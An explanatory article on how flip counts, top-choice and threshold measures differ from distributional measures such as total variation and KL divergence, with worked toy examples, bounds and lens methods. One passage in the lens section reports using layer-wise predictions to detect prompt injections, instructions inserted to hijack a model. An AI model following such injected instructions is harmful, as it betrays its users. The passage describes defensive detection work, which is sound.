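# Top-choice and threshold measures versus distributional measures in interpretability and model evaluation

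## Output distributions and the numbers that summarise them

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers collect millions of these probabilities and reduce them to summary statistics, single numbers that each describe many outputs or internal activations. Some of these statistics record only whether a threshold was crossed, such as whether the model's most likely answer changed. Others record how far the probabilities moved, and the two kinds can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in its criticism of a test that inserts a word into a question and checks whether the model's leading answer changes. If the question has two possible answers, a word that moves the probability of one from 49% to 51% changes the leading answer, so the test counts it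 as relevant. The test counts a word that moves the probability from 1% to 49% as irrelevant, although the shift is 24 times as large.

Behavioural evaluation measures what a model outputs on a set of test inputs. Interpretability, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, goes beyond outputs and aims to explain what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour. Both need summary numbers because the raw output is enormous. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 questions and kept its scores for the first token (a word or word fragment) of each answer. Each first token had 152,064 scores, which makes 76 million in total. When Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared a model's behaviour on chips from two makers in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language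 Models*, the scores for 128 responses filled about 13 gigabytes.

Interpretability experiments produce many output distributions, because the researcher alters one internal component, reruns the model, and repeats this for every component of interest. Barez and colleagues write the effect of each alteration as M(original output) − M(altered output), where M is a function that turns an output into one number, so an alteration that changes the output but not the value of M is recorded as having no effect.

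### From scores to probabilities

Researchers call the model's raw scores logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of option v, the sum runs over all options u, and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model has only three options after "The dog chased", with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

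Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of these probabilities, because the constant cancels. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The logit for "cat" is 1.0 higher than the logit for "ball", so "cat" is e, or about 2.72, times as likely. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a single option's probability depends on every logit, because all of them enter the sum. The probability of "cat" can therefore fall even if its own logit doesn't change.

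The model still has to produce a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable option, called the argmax or top choice. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the toy model would write "cat" about two times in three and "car" one time in ten. At a temperature of T = 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.50, but "cat" remains the top choice at every temperature. Some systems also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the k most probable options and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, the toy model would choose "cat" 73% of the time and "ball" 27%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats greedy decoding as the special case k = 1, in which temperature makes no difference.

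Given the text so far, the top choice determines what a greedy decoder writes next. Sampling also depends on the other probabilities, as does training a small "student" model to imitate a larger model's probabilities. Fuadi and colleagues note that the student's training targets change whenever those probabilities change, even if the larger model still picks the same token.

### One example and two changes

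Suppose an intervention raises the logit of "ball" from 1.0 to 1.9, and a second raises it from 1.9 to 2.1. The other two logits don't change. The first table covers measures of a single distribution. All logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | "ball" at 1.0 | "ball" at 1.9 | "ball" at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of cat, ball, car | softmax | 0.659, 0.242, 0.099 | 0.487, 0.440, 0.073 | 0.444, 0.490, 0.066 |
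| Top choice (argmax) | the v with the largest P(v) | cat | cat | ball |
| Margin in probability | P(first) − P(second) | 0.417 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Margin in logits | z(first) − z(second) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logit difference, cat and ball | z(cat) − z(ball) | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit difference, cat and car | z(cat) − z(car) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Probability mass on ball and car | Σ P(v) over the chosen set | 0.341 | 0.513 | 0.556 |
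| Entropy | −Σ P(v) log P(v) | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.890 |

The second table compares the distribution P before a change with the distribution Q after it.

| Measure | Formula | "ball" from 1.0 to 1.9 | "ball" from 1.9 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 1 if the top choices of P and Q differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs(P(v) − Q(v)) | 0.198 | 0.050 |
| KL divergence, P to Q | Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)) | 0.085 | 0.005 |
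| KL divergence, Q to P | Σ Q(v) log(Q(v)/P(v)) | 0.093 | 0.005 |

The first change nearly doubles the probability of "ball" but produces no flip. The second change is a quarter as large in total variation and about a seventeenth as large in KL divergence, but it produces a flip. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs without a flip, so it is 50% over these two comparisons. Studies of compressed models use "flip" more narrowly, for a change between a correct and an incorrect answer. Under that definition, a change in the top choice from "ball" to "car" is not a flip if "cat" is correct, because both answers are wrong.

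The margin is the top option's lead over the runner-up, so it is 0.1 logits both just before and just after "ball" overtakes "cat". The logit difference compares two answers that the researcher names in advance, so its sign reverses when one overtakes the other. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and log 3, or 1.10, when the three are equal. If "cat" and "ball" exchanged probabilities, the entropy would stay the same. Probability mass is the total probability of a chosen set of options, here the two inanimate ones. After the first change, the model is more likely than not to produce an inanimate noun when sampled, although its top choice is still an animal.

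Total variation is the largest change in probability for any set of options, so a value of 0.198 means that no set's probability rose or fell by more than 19.8 percentage points. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two distributions, weighted by the first. For small shifts in the logits, total variation grows roughly in proportion to the shift and KL divergence grows roughly with its square, so their sizes are hard to compare by eye. Wu and Xu measured both when they ran their model in two 16-bit number formats and compared each with a 32-bit reference. The coarser format had about 8 times the total variation of the finer one and 70 times the KL divergence. The finer format changed 3 of 500 top choices, and the coarser format changed 9.

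KL divergence is also asymmetric. For the move from 1% to 49% that opened this section, it is 0.62 in one direction and 1.57 in the other. Siegel and colleagues preferred total variation because it is symmetric and gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which seldom affect a classification. In theory, softmax never outputs exactly zero, but computers can round very small probabilities to zero, which can make KL infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this happening with the small model Pythia-160M.

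Total variation and KL divergence can rank the same distributions in opposite orders. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took the labels that 100 crowd workers had given to pairs of sentences, marking whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared other distributions with them. By total variation, the labels of four expert linguists were closer to the crowd's than a uniform distribution was (0.296 against 0.350), but by KL divergence they were much further away (3.604 against 0.364). A likely reason is that four people often leave one of the three labels with no votes, and KL divergence becomes very large when a distribution gives almost no probability to a label that the crowd used. Such a large penalty is appropriate if the distribution has to predict individual crowd votes without ever ruling one out, but much less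 so if the question is how much probability is in the wrong place.

### Cutoffs, and how much of the output a measure reads

Whether a measure has a cutoff is independent of how much of the output it uses, though the two properties are easy to confuse. A threshold measure records only which side of the cutoff a result falls on, while a graded measure changes continuously.

| | One option | A pair or a chosen set | All options |
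|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | whether the right answer's probability exceeds 50% | whether a logit difference is positive | top choice, flip, top-1 agreement |
| Graded | probability of the right answer | logit difference, margin, probability mass | total variation, KL divergence, entropy |

The margin doesn't quite fit in the middle column, because its value depends only on the two leading options, though finding them requires ranking all the options. This report usually uses "distributional measure" to mean a graded measure computed from probabilities over several options. The term includes probability mass and the measures in the lower right, but excludes the logit difference, which is graded but uses only two options. A researcher who had measured the logit difference between "cat" and "car" would have found 1.9 in all three columns of the first table and reported no change.

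Sometimes a researcher wants a measure that ignores part of the distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss experiments that replace an internal activation with one from another run and observe the output. If the question is how a model decides between "Mary" and "John", the logit difference between the two names ignores any component that only makes names in general more likely. KL divergence would detect that component because it compares the full output distributions. A logit difference can also compare groups of words. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged logits over a set of animate words and a set of inanimate words, then took the difference. It also tried a difference of average probabilities but rejected it because the values were numerically compressed.

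Any graded measure becomes a threshold measure once someone picks a cutoff, which is called binarization. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses logit difference both ways to evaluate circuits, the subsets of a model's components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. It first tests the sign: a working circuit should give a positive logit difference on a normal prompt and a negative one on an altered prompt. The gap between the two values then serves as a graded measure of strength. Barez and colleagues define "behavioural coverage" as the share of inputs on which altering a component has an effect of at least some minimum τ.

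Where a threshold is set can matter as much as whether one is used. With the cat–ball logit difference as the effect and τ = 0.5, the coverage rule counts the first change in the toy example, which shifts the difference by 0.9, but not the second, which shifts it by 0.2. The flip test, which is also a threshold measure, gave the opposite answers. Barez and colleagues warn that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibrating against data.

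Measures that look fully graded can also contain cutoffs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes models trained to have some quirk, and a score for how legible the quirk is in their internal activations. The score is the total probability of the tokens relevant to the quirk, but a second language model first classifies each of the top 100 tokens as relevant or irrelevant. A borderline token therefore contributes all of its probability or none, and the token ranked 101st contributes nothing.

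Averaging also disguises a cutoff. Accuracy over 500 questions moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points and looks continuous on a graph, but each question is scored 0 or 1. If the margin shrank from 1.0 logits to 0.1 on one question, or on all 500, the count of flips would not change. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) supplements accuracy with KL divergence and with the rate at which the circuit and the original model choose the same candidate, because accuracy cannot show whether a circuit reproduces the full model's output. Fuadi and colleagues found that such measures can disagree. Running one model at higher numerical precision on the second maker's chip cut its KL divergence from the output on the first maker's chip by 37%, but the number of matching top choices fell by two.

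## When a shift in probabilities changes the top choice

In the toy example above, the smaller change flipped the top choice because "ball" started close behind "cat". The smaller the initial margin between the top two choices, the smaller the shift that can change the top choice. But a shift of any size can leave the top choice unchanged, which is why flip counts and distributional measures can disagree so badly.

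### The smallest shift that can cause a flip

Let P be the distribution before a change and Q the distribution after it. Let a be the original top choice, and m its margin in probability. Suppose some other option j is the top choice afterwards. Before the change, j was at least m behind a, so m ≤ P(a) − P(j). After the change Q(j) is at least as large as Q(a), so adding Q(j) − Q(a) to the right-hand side cannot make it smaller. Rearranged, this gives:

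m ≤ [P(a) − Q(a)] + [Q(j) − P(j)]

The first bracket is how much probability a lost, and the second is how much j gained. Total variation is all the probability that moves from the losing options to the gaining ones, so neither bracket can exceed it. A flip therefore needs a total variation of at least m/2. Felicio (2026) proved this bound in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* and checked it on compressed and otherwise perturbed copies of language models. The bound held at all 2.76 million token positions where the top choice had changed.

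Pinsker's inequality turns this into a condition on KL divergence. KL, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is at least twice the square of total variation. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this in two steps. First, it divides the options into any two groups and adds up the probabilities within each, which cannot increase KL. Second, if the first group has probability p before the change and q after it, the KL between the two-group distributions is at least 2(p − q)². When the first group is the set whose probability changes most, the gap between p and q equals the total variation. Since a flip needs a total variation of at least m/2, it needs a KL of at least m²/2.

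For the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the margin is 0.3, so a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.15 and, by Pinsker's inequality, a KL of at least 0.045. The smallest sufficient change moves 0.15 from the first option to the second, which produces a tie at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Moving any more produces a flip, so the bound on total variation is exact. The KL of this change is 0.6 log(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.45) = 0.051, slightly more than the Pinsker bound. For KL in the other direction, from Q to P, the minimum is −log(1 − (√0.6 − √0.3)²), or 0.053, which follows from a lemma in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) about a family of divergences that has KL as a limiting case.

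Equivalently, if KL is below m²/2, the top choice has not changed. Mirzanejad (2026) applied this bound to three small language models in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*. The experiment restricted one attention head at a time to four earlier tokens and compared the model's next-token distribution with the unrestricted model's. KL was low enough to rule out a change in 152 of 180 cases. The top choice changed in only 4 of the other 28, so a KL above the bound is weak evidence of a change.

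The guarantee also applies to one distribution at a time, whereas studies usually report a mean KL over many tokens. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that mean KL limits the mean total variation but does not determine whether top choices stay the same. A mean KL just above 0.0002 nats could flip the top choice at every token if all the margins were 0.02, but at no more than about one token in 2,000 if they were all 0.9, because each flip would then need at least 0.405 nats.

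The converse of the bound is false, since a large shift in probabilities can leave the top choice unchanged. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) produces a flip with a total variation of only 0.02 and a KL of 0.0008. A change from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) produces no flip, although its total variation is 0.64 and its KL is 1.95, about 2,400 times as large. In the second example the model goes from near-guessing to near-certainty, and anyone who samples from it will see the difference. With n options, a distribution can move from almost uniform to almost certain without a flip, so total variation can get arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is almost the maximum possible value of 1.

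### What a flip rate measures

A flip rate depends on how hard an intervention pushes and on how many items were near the boundary to begin with. Suppose a test consists of questions with two possible answers, A and B, and let d be the logit difference between A and B. An intervention lowers d by the same amount on every question. With a push of 0.5, the questions that flip are those where d was between 0 and 0.5. If d follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the normal curve gives the share of all questions that flip:

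| Push towards B, in logits | Flips when the mean of d is 2 | Flips when the mean of d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 19.1% |
| 1.0 | 13.6% | 38.3% |
| 1.5 | 28.6% | 53.3% |

A push of 0.5 flips more than four times as many questions on the second test as on the first. Flipping 19% of the first test's questions would take a push of about 1.2. A flip rate of 19% alone therefore can't distinguish a strong intervention on a confident model from a weak one on a less confident model. On a single test, flip rates rank uniform pushes correctly because the margins are the same, but they can distort the pushes' relative sizes. Doubling the push from 0.5 to 1.0 triples the flips on the first test and doubles them on the second. The mean change in d would equal the push on either test.

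For a small push, the flip rate is roughly the size of the push times the density of items at the boundary. Felicio used a version of this for compressed models, where pushes vary in size and can widen or narrow the margin. Close to the boundary, about half of the pushes narrowed the margin, and only those can cause a flip, so the predicted flip rate is half the density of margins near zero times the average size of the push. On five collections of text, the typical measured rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction.

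When a model stores its logits in a coarse 16-bit format, two different scores can round to the same value, so the top two tokens are sometimes exactly tied. In Felicio's data, this happened at a median of 1.2% of steps, and at up to 6.2% for some combinations of model and text. The slightest disturbance can flip a tie, so ties accounted for most flips under the mildest forms of compression.

Across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, the flip rate was close to the mean total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. The bound allows several times as many flips as occurred, so it doesn't explain this closeness, but a simple case does. Suppose only two tokens compete, with a logit margin of g. A small push changes the leading token's probability by the size of the push times σ(g)σ(−g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).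 This factor is 0.25 at a margin of zero and shrinks as the margin grows, and the area under its curve from zero upward is ½. If all margins in the relevant range are equally common, the mean total variation is therefore half their density times the average size of the push. The flip rate has the same formula.

In real text, small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, but tokens outside the top two also change in probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel under compression, which causes changes that resemble random noise. A deliberate intervention on a model's internals need not follow this pattern. For example, an intervention that widened every margin would produce substantial total variation but no flips. Even under compression, the ratio was sometimes lower, with a median of 0.91 on computer code for one model outside the original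 set.

Mean KL is harder to convert into flips. It grows with the square of a small push, so cutting it to a quarter only halves the flips. Averaging also discards how the KL is spread across tokens. Suppose each token in a set of 100 has a KL of 0.01, while in another set of 100, one token has a KL of 1 and the rest have zero. The mean KL is 0.01 in both sets. All 100 tokens in the first set could flip if their margins were below 0.14, but at most one could flip in the second. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean total variation can reach 0.071 in the first set but only 0.0071 in the second.

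Felicio found this pattern in real text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models are nearly certain of most tokens and most of the divergence comes from a few tokens, so a given KL corresponds to fewer flips than on ordinary prose. Across models and texts, flips per unit of √KL varied fourfold. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 0.2% of pairs that shared a model and a text, but in 10.8% of pairs that differed in both. For total variation, the figures were 0.0% and 1.3%.

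### The statistical cost of a cutoff

Researchers often use a summary statistic as a variable in a further analysis, for example to test whether inputs that activate a neuron strongly also have larger effects on the output. Turning a graded variable into a yes-or-no one weakens its correlation with other variables. Psychologists have long done this by splitting questionnaire scores into "high" and "low" groups. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) showed that splitting a normally distributed variable at its median multiplies its correlation with another variable by 0.798, and the variance it explains by 0.637.

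The second factor is 2/π, and the derivation is short. Let X and Y be normal variables with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation r. Then Y = rX + e, where e is noise independent of X. Let D be +1 when X is above its median and −1 when it is below. D also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with Y is the average of DY. The noise averages out, which leaves r times the average of DX. But DX is just the absolute value of X, whose average is

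2 ∫ x φ(x) dx = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs from zero to infinity. Squaring the factor gives the variance explained: r² becomes (2/π)r², a loss of 36%.

The loss grows as the cutoff moves away from the middle. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives the general factor as φ(c)/√(p(1 − p)), where c is the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean and p is the share of cases above it. With the cutoff one standard deviation from the mean, the split variable explains 44% of the variance that the original did. Flips are often rare, which puts the cutoff far from the middle. If a yes-or-no measure stands in for a normal variable and is positive on 4.4% of items, as in the table above, it explains 21% of the variance that the original did. A study looking for a weak correlation would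 need nearly five times as many items to make up for the loss.

Cohen compared the effect of a median split to discarding data. With a true correlation of 0.3 and 80 cases, a standard significance test detects the relationship 78% of the time. After a median split, it does so only 57% of the time, as often as it would with 50 unsplit cases. In a simulated example by MacCallum and colleagues, 50 cases had a correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03). After a median split, the correlation fell to 0.21 (p = 0.15) and was no longer statistically significant.

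Cutting both variables lowers the correlation further, to 2 arcsin(r)/π, so 0.40 falls to 0.26. Cohen instead applied the factor of 0.798 twice, which MacCallum and colleagues identify as a mistake. The error is small for weak correlations, but for a correlation of 0.9 Cohen's method gives 0.57 instead of the correct 0.71.

Splitting a variable at its median usually weakens its correlation with another variable, but chance can hide this loss in a single sample. When MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.3, the median split raised the sample correlation in 2,430 of them. If a researcher runs the analysis with and without the split and keeps the stronger result, that result therefore does not show that the split was justified.

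All these figures assume normal variables. Cohen thought the correlation factors might be 1% to 15% higher in real behavioural data, which still leaves a substantial loss. Per-token KL values can be much further from normal, as on GSM8K, so 0.637 is only a rough guide in such cases. MacCallum and colleagues recommend transforming a badly skewed variable, or fitting a curve, rather than splitting it.

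### When a cutoff is the better measure

A cutoff is most clearly justified when the decision itself matters. If a system always writes the most probable token, or reuses stored outputs that a new version of the model has to match exactly, then a change that leaves every top choice in place has no consequences. Felicio recommends counting flips directly here, on the prompts the system will actually face, since this takes no more computation than KL. Mirzanejad, for example, compared two rules for choosing which 128 earlier tokens a model may attend to. The rules gave slightly different KL values, but in each of 90 paired tests the model wrote the same 24 tokens under both, so the difference in KL is irrelevant to a user of those outputs.

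In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. When the system samples, the larger model accepts a drafted token with probability exactly one minus the total variation between the two models' distributions. When the system always takes the top choice, the larger model accepts a token only if the two models' top choices agree. The right measure for comparing the same two models can therefore depend on the decoding setting.

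Reducing noise is the other common justification for using a cutoff. MacCallum and colleagues describe the argument that if the true variable has only two values, the variation within each group is measurement error, and a cutoff removes it. This helps only when the groups are far enough apart relative to the noise. Suppose the true value is +1 or −1, equally often, and the measurement adds normal noise with standard deviation s. The raw measurement correlates with the truth at 1/√(1 + s²), and its sign correlates with the truth at 2Φ(1/s) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. When s is 0.5, the sign has the higher correlation, at 0.95 against 0.89. When s is 2, it has the lower one, at 0.38 against 0.45. The two correlations are equal when the group averages are about 2.4 noise standard deviations apart.

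A cutoff therefore helps when there are two well-separated groups and the variation within each is noise. If the noise is so large that the groups overlap heavily, the graded value is better even though most of its variation is noise, and the loss from the cutoff approaches the same factor of 0.798. Cohen likewise rejected the argument that splitting a crude measurement loses nothing, because splitting adds its own error. Whether two groups exist should be tested. MacCallum and colleagues mention one method, the mixture model, which fits several overlapping distributions to the scores.

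### Weaknesses of KL divergence

KL is not a natural replacement for a flip count, because its two directions measure different things. KL from the original model to the changed one is large when the changed model almost never writes something the original often would. KL from the changed model to the original is large when the changed model writes something the original almost never would. *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (Osaki, 2026) gives an example with ten options, in which the first distribution gives the third option a probability of one in a million and the second gives it 25%. KL is 0.351 from the first to the second and 2.934 from the second to the first. If the first distribution is the original model, reporting only the usual direction, from original to changed, gives the smaller number even though the model has acquired a completely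 new answer. Felicio used that direction because the question was how compression disturbs the original model's own choices, but a search for new behaviour needs KL from the changed model to the original.

The same example shows how strongly a single unlikely option can affect KL divergence. If the option's original probability were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, KL would fall from 2.934 to about 1.2, while total variation would remain about 0.25. The top choice is the seventh option throughout, so a flip count would be zero. Researchers commonly keep KL from becoming infinite by smoothing, which adds a little probability to every option, but the result then depends partly on how much they add.

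Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are very unlikely at any given step, and systems that truncate the distribution never sample them. Some studies therefore compute KL over only the k most probable tokens. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) takes each model's top k tokens, rescales each set's probabilities to sum to one, and sums over the original model's set. For a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, storing the full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes per position, while storing the top 60 tokens takes 480 bytes.

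Rescaling discards how much probability lies outside the top k. In the toy example of "cat", "ball" and "car", suppose the logit of "car" rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of "car" then goes from 0.099 to 0.196, which gives a total variation of 0.097 and a full KL of 0.035. But "cat" and "ball" remain the top two and their probabilities keep the same ratio, so the rescaled KL for k = 2 is zero.

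Nikolić and colleagues partly address this. If one of the original model's top tokens is missing from the compressed model's top k, they give it a fixed log-probability of −10. This keeps the result finite and records that the token has dropped out, but it also introduces a cutoff into a graded measure. When k is 60, a token that slips from 60th place to 61st is treated as having a probability of about 0.00005, even if its real probability is much higher.

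Felicio's alternative keeps the top 64 tokens and combines all the others into a single extra option, which would capture the change in "car". Combining tokens can lower KL or total variation but never raise them, so the full measure is at least as large as the value computed this way, and it could be large even when that value is small. In practice, the full-vocabulary figures were only slightly higher, by a median of 0.3% for KL and 0.1% for total variation.

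Total variation avoids most of these problems. It is symmetric, never exceeds 1, and needs no smoothing. It also remains informative for large changes, where KL exceeds 2 nats and Pinsker's inequality no longer gives a bound below total variation's maximum of 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks both measures partly because KL can greatly overstate total variation when the change is concentrated on a few tokens.

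However, total variation is insensitive to large relative changes in the probability of rare outputs. If the probability of an unusual output rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, total variation is only 0.001, and KL is 0.001 in one direction and 0.006 in the other. Yet the model would produce that output a thousand times as often, which matters if it answers millions of queries. Detecting a change in a particular rare output therefore requires tracking its probability directly.

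Neither KL nor total variation depends on which answer is correct. A change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) has a KL of 0.081 whether it corrects a mistake or introduces one. Nikolić and colleagues count the questions that only the compressed model gets right and those that only the original gets right. The difference between these counts determines the change in score, but among lightly compressed models, KL mostly tracked their sum. This is one reason KL can fail to predict benchmark scores. Felicio reports an extreme case in which two methods of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B had matched divergence and nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

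## Reading predictions and information from hidden layers

Researchers also apply these measures to a model's intermediate layers, using lenses and probes. A lens converts a layer's activations into a distribution over tokens, and a probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech. The results can reflect the lens or probe as well as the layer.

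### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state for each token in the text. Each layer ℓ computes an update F from the hidden state h and adds it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector with an operation called LayerNorm and multiplies it by a matrix W, the unembedding, to get one logit per token. Softmax then gives the probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies these final steps to a middle layer:

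logits at layer ℓ = LayerNorm(h(ℓ)) W

This shortcut treats later updates as zero and assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the shortcut fails on several models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top choice was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next one. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities and the model's final output probabilities over many positions. The KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits in most layers (a bit is 0.69 nats). By the same measure, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differed from one with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits.

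Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

logits at layer ℓ = LayerNorm(A h(ℓ) + b) W

The matrix converts between the two layers' formats, and the vector accounts for the average effect of the skipped updates. Belrose and colleagues trained both by running ordinary text through the frozen model and adjusting A and b to minimise the KL from the final output to the lens's output. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the actual next token better. It also used much the same information as the model. When they erased directions from the hidden state at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's (a rank correlation of 0.89, with both effects measured by KL).

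A drawback of training a lens on the final output is that it learns to predict what later layers will produce. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) cites an observation by the developers of a rival method that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. If a tuned lens outputs "cat" at layer 3, "cat" is predictable from that layer, but the model may still need its later layers to arrive at it.

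### When has the model settled on its prediction?

Suppose a five-layer model processes "The dog chased" and a lens gives the following distributions. The last row is the model's actual output, from the earlier toy example.

| Layer | Probabilities of cat, ball, car | Top choice | KL from the final output | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.30 | ball | 0.230 | 1.096 |
| 2 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.10 | ball | 0.422 | 0.847 |
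| 3 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | cat | 0.099 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 | cat | 0.001 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 0.659, 0.242, 0.099 | cat | 0 | 0.847 |

The prediction settles at layer 2 when measured by entropy, which stays within 0.02 of its final value from there on. It settles at layer 3 when measured by top choice, and at layer 4 if "settled" means a KL below 0.01. KL rises between layers 1 and 2 because the distribution becomes confident in the wrong token.

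The right layer for stopping the computation early depends on how the next token is chosen. Someone who always writes the top choice can stop at layer 3. Someone who samples should wait for layer 4, because at layer 3 the model would still write "ball" 45% of the time instead of 24%. Entropy is a poor guide in both cases, since it doesn't depend on which token leads.

To pick out a layer with KL or entropy, someone must first choose a tolerance. A KL tolerance of 0.1 would give layer 3. The final margin is 0.417, so by the bound in the previous section, "cat" must lead at any layer whose KL is below 0.087. A tolerance stricter than that therefore can't give an earlier layer than the top-choice measure does. When the final output is nearly tied, even a strict tolerance can give an earlier layer, because a layer can then have a tiny KL from the output but a different top choice.

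The first layer whose top choice matches the final one can also match by accident. If layer 1 had given "cat" 0.36 and "ball" 0.34, it would have qualified, even though "ball" leads at layer 2. Belrose and colleagues avoid this by defining "prediction depth" as the number of layers after which the top choice stops changing. They tested whether this depth reflects difficulty by comparing it with how late in training Pythia-12B's answer to each question became fixed. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 multiple-choice tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, it was −0.34, compared with 0.59 for the tuned lens. Both lenses used the same definition of prediction depth, so the choice of lens alone reversed the result.

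They kept the graded values for another application, detecting prompt injections, which are inserted instructions that hijack a model. They recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer and looked for unusual patterns. The detectors' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal prompt, was 0.98 or higher on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector that used one middle layer's hidden states directly reached 1.00 on the same five, so converting them to probabilities was not essential on those tasks.

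### Training lenses on large models

Training a tuned lens by KL requires computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position and for every lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues wanted 482 lenses for a model with 70 billion parameters, so they tried two methods that need less computation. "Top-k" is a rescaled KL over the model's k most probable tokens, like the one in the previous section. Their alternative, "Top-k+IS", computes the k most probable tokens' terms exactly, without rescaling, and estimates the rest from a random sample. It weights each sampled term so that the estimate equals the full KL on average.

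In the earlier example, the rescaled KL for k = 2 was zero although the probability of "car" had nearly doubled. In Top-k+IS, the exact terms for "cat" and "ball" sum to 0.103 and the sampled term for "car" is −0.068, which gives the correct total of 0.035.

They used each method to train lenses for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They then measured the full KL divergence from the model's output to each lens's output, where a lower value means a closer match.

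| Training method | Tokens scored | Final layer | Mean of all layers | First four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | all | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| Top-k | 512 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 1.631 |
| Top-k+IS | 256 + 256 | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 0.046 | 0.780 | 1.413 |
| Top-k+IS | 512 + 512 | 0.067 | 0.649 | 1.073 |

Top-k is better at the final layer, while Top-k+IS is better on average and in the early layers. When Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the early-layer and average rankings held, but part of the final-layer gap was seed variation. Top-k does badly in early layers, probably because it doesn't penalize probability on tokens outside the top k, and an untrained early-layer lens puts a lot there. A study of when predictions settle depends on the early and middle layers, where Top-k is clearly worse. Someone who checked only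 the final layer would miss this and choose Top-k, which also uses less memory.

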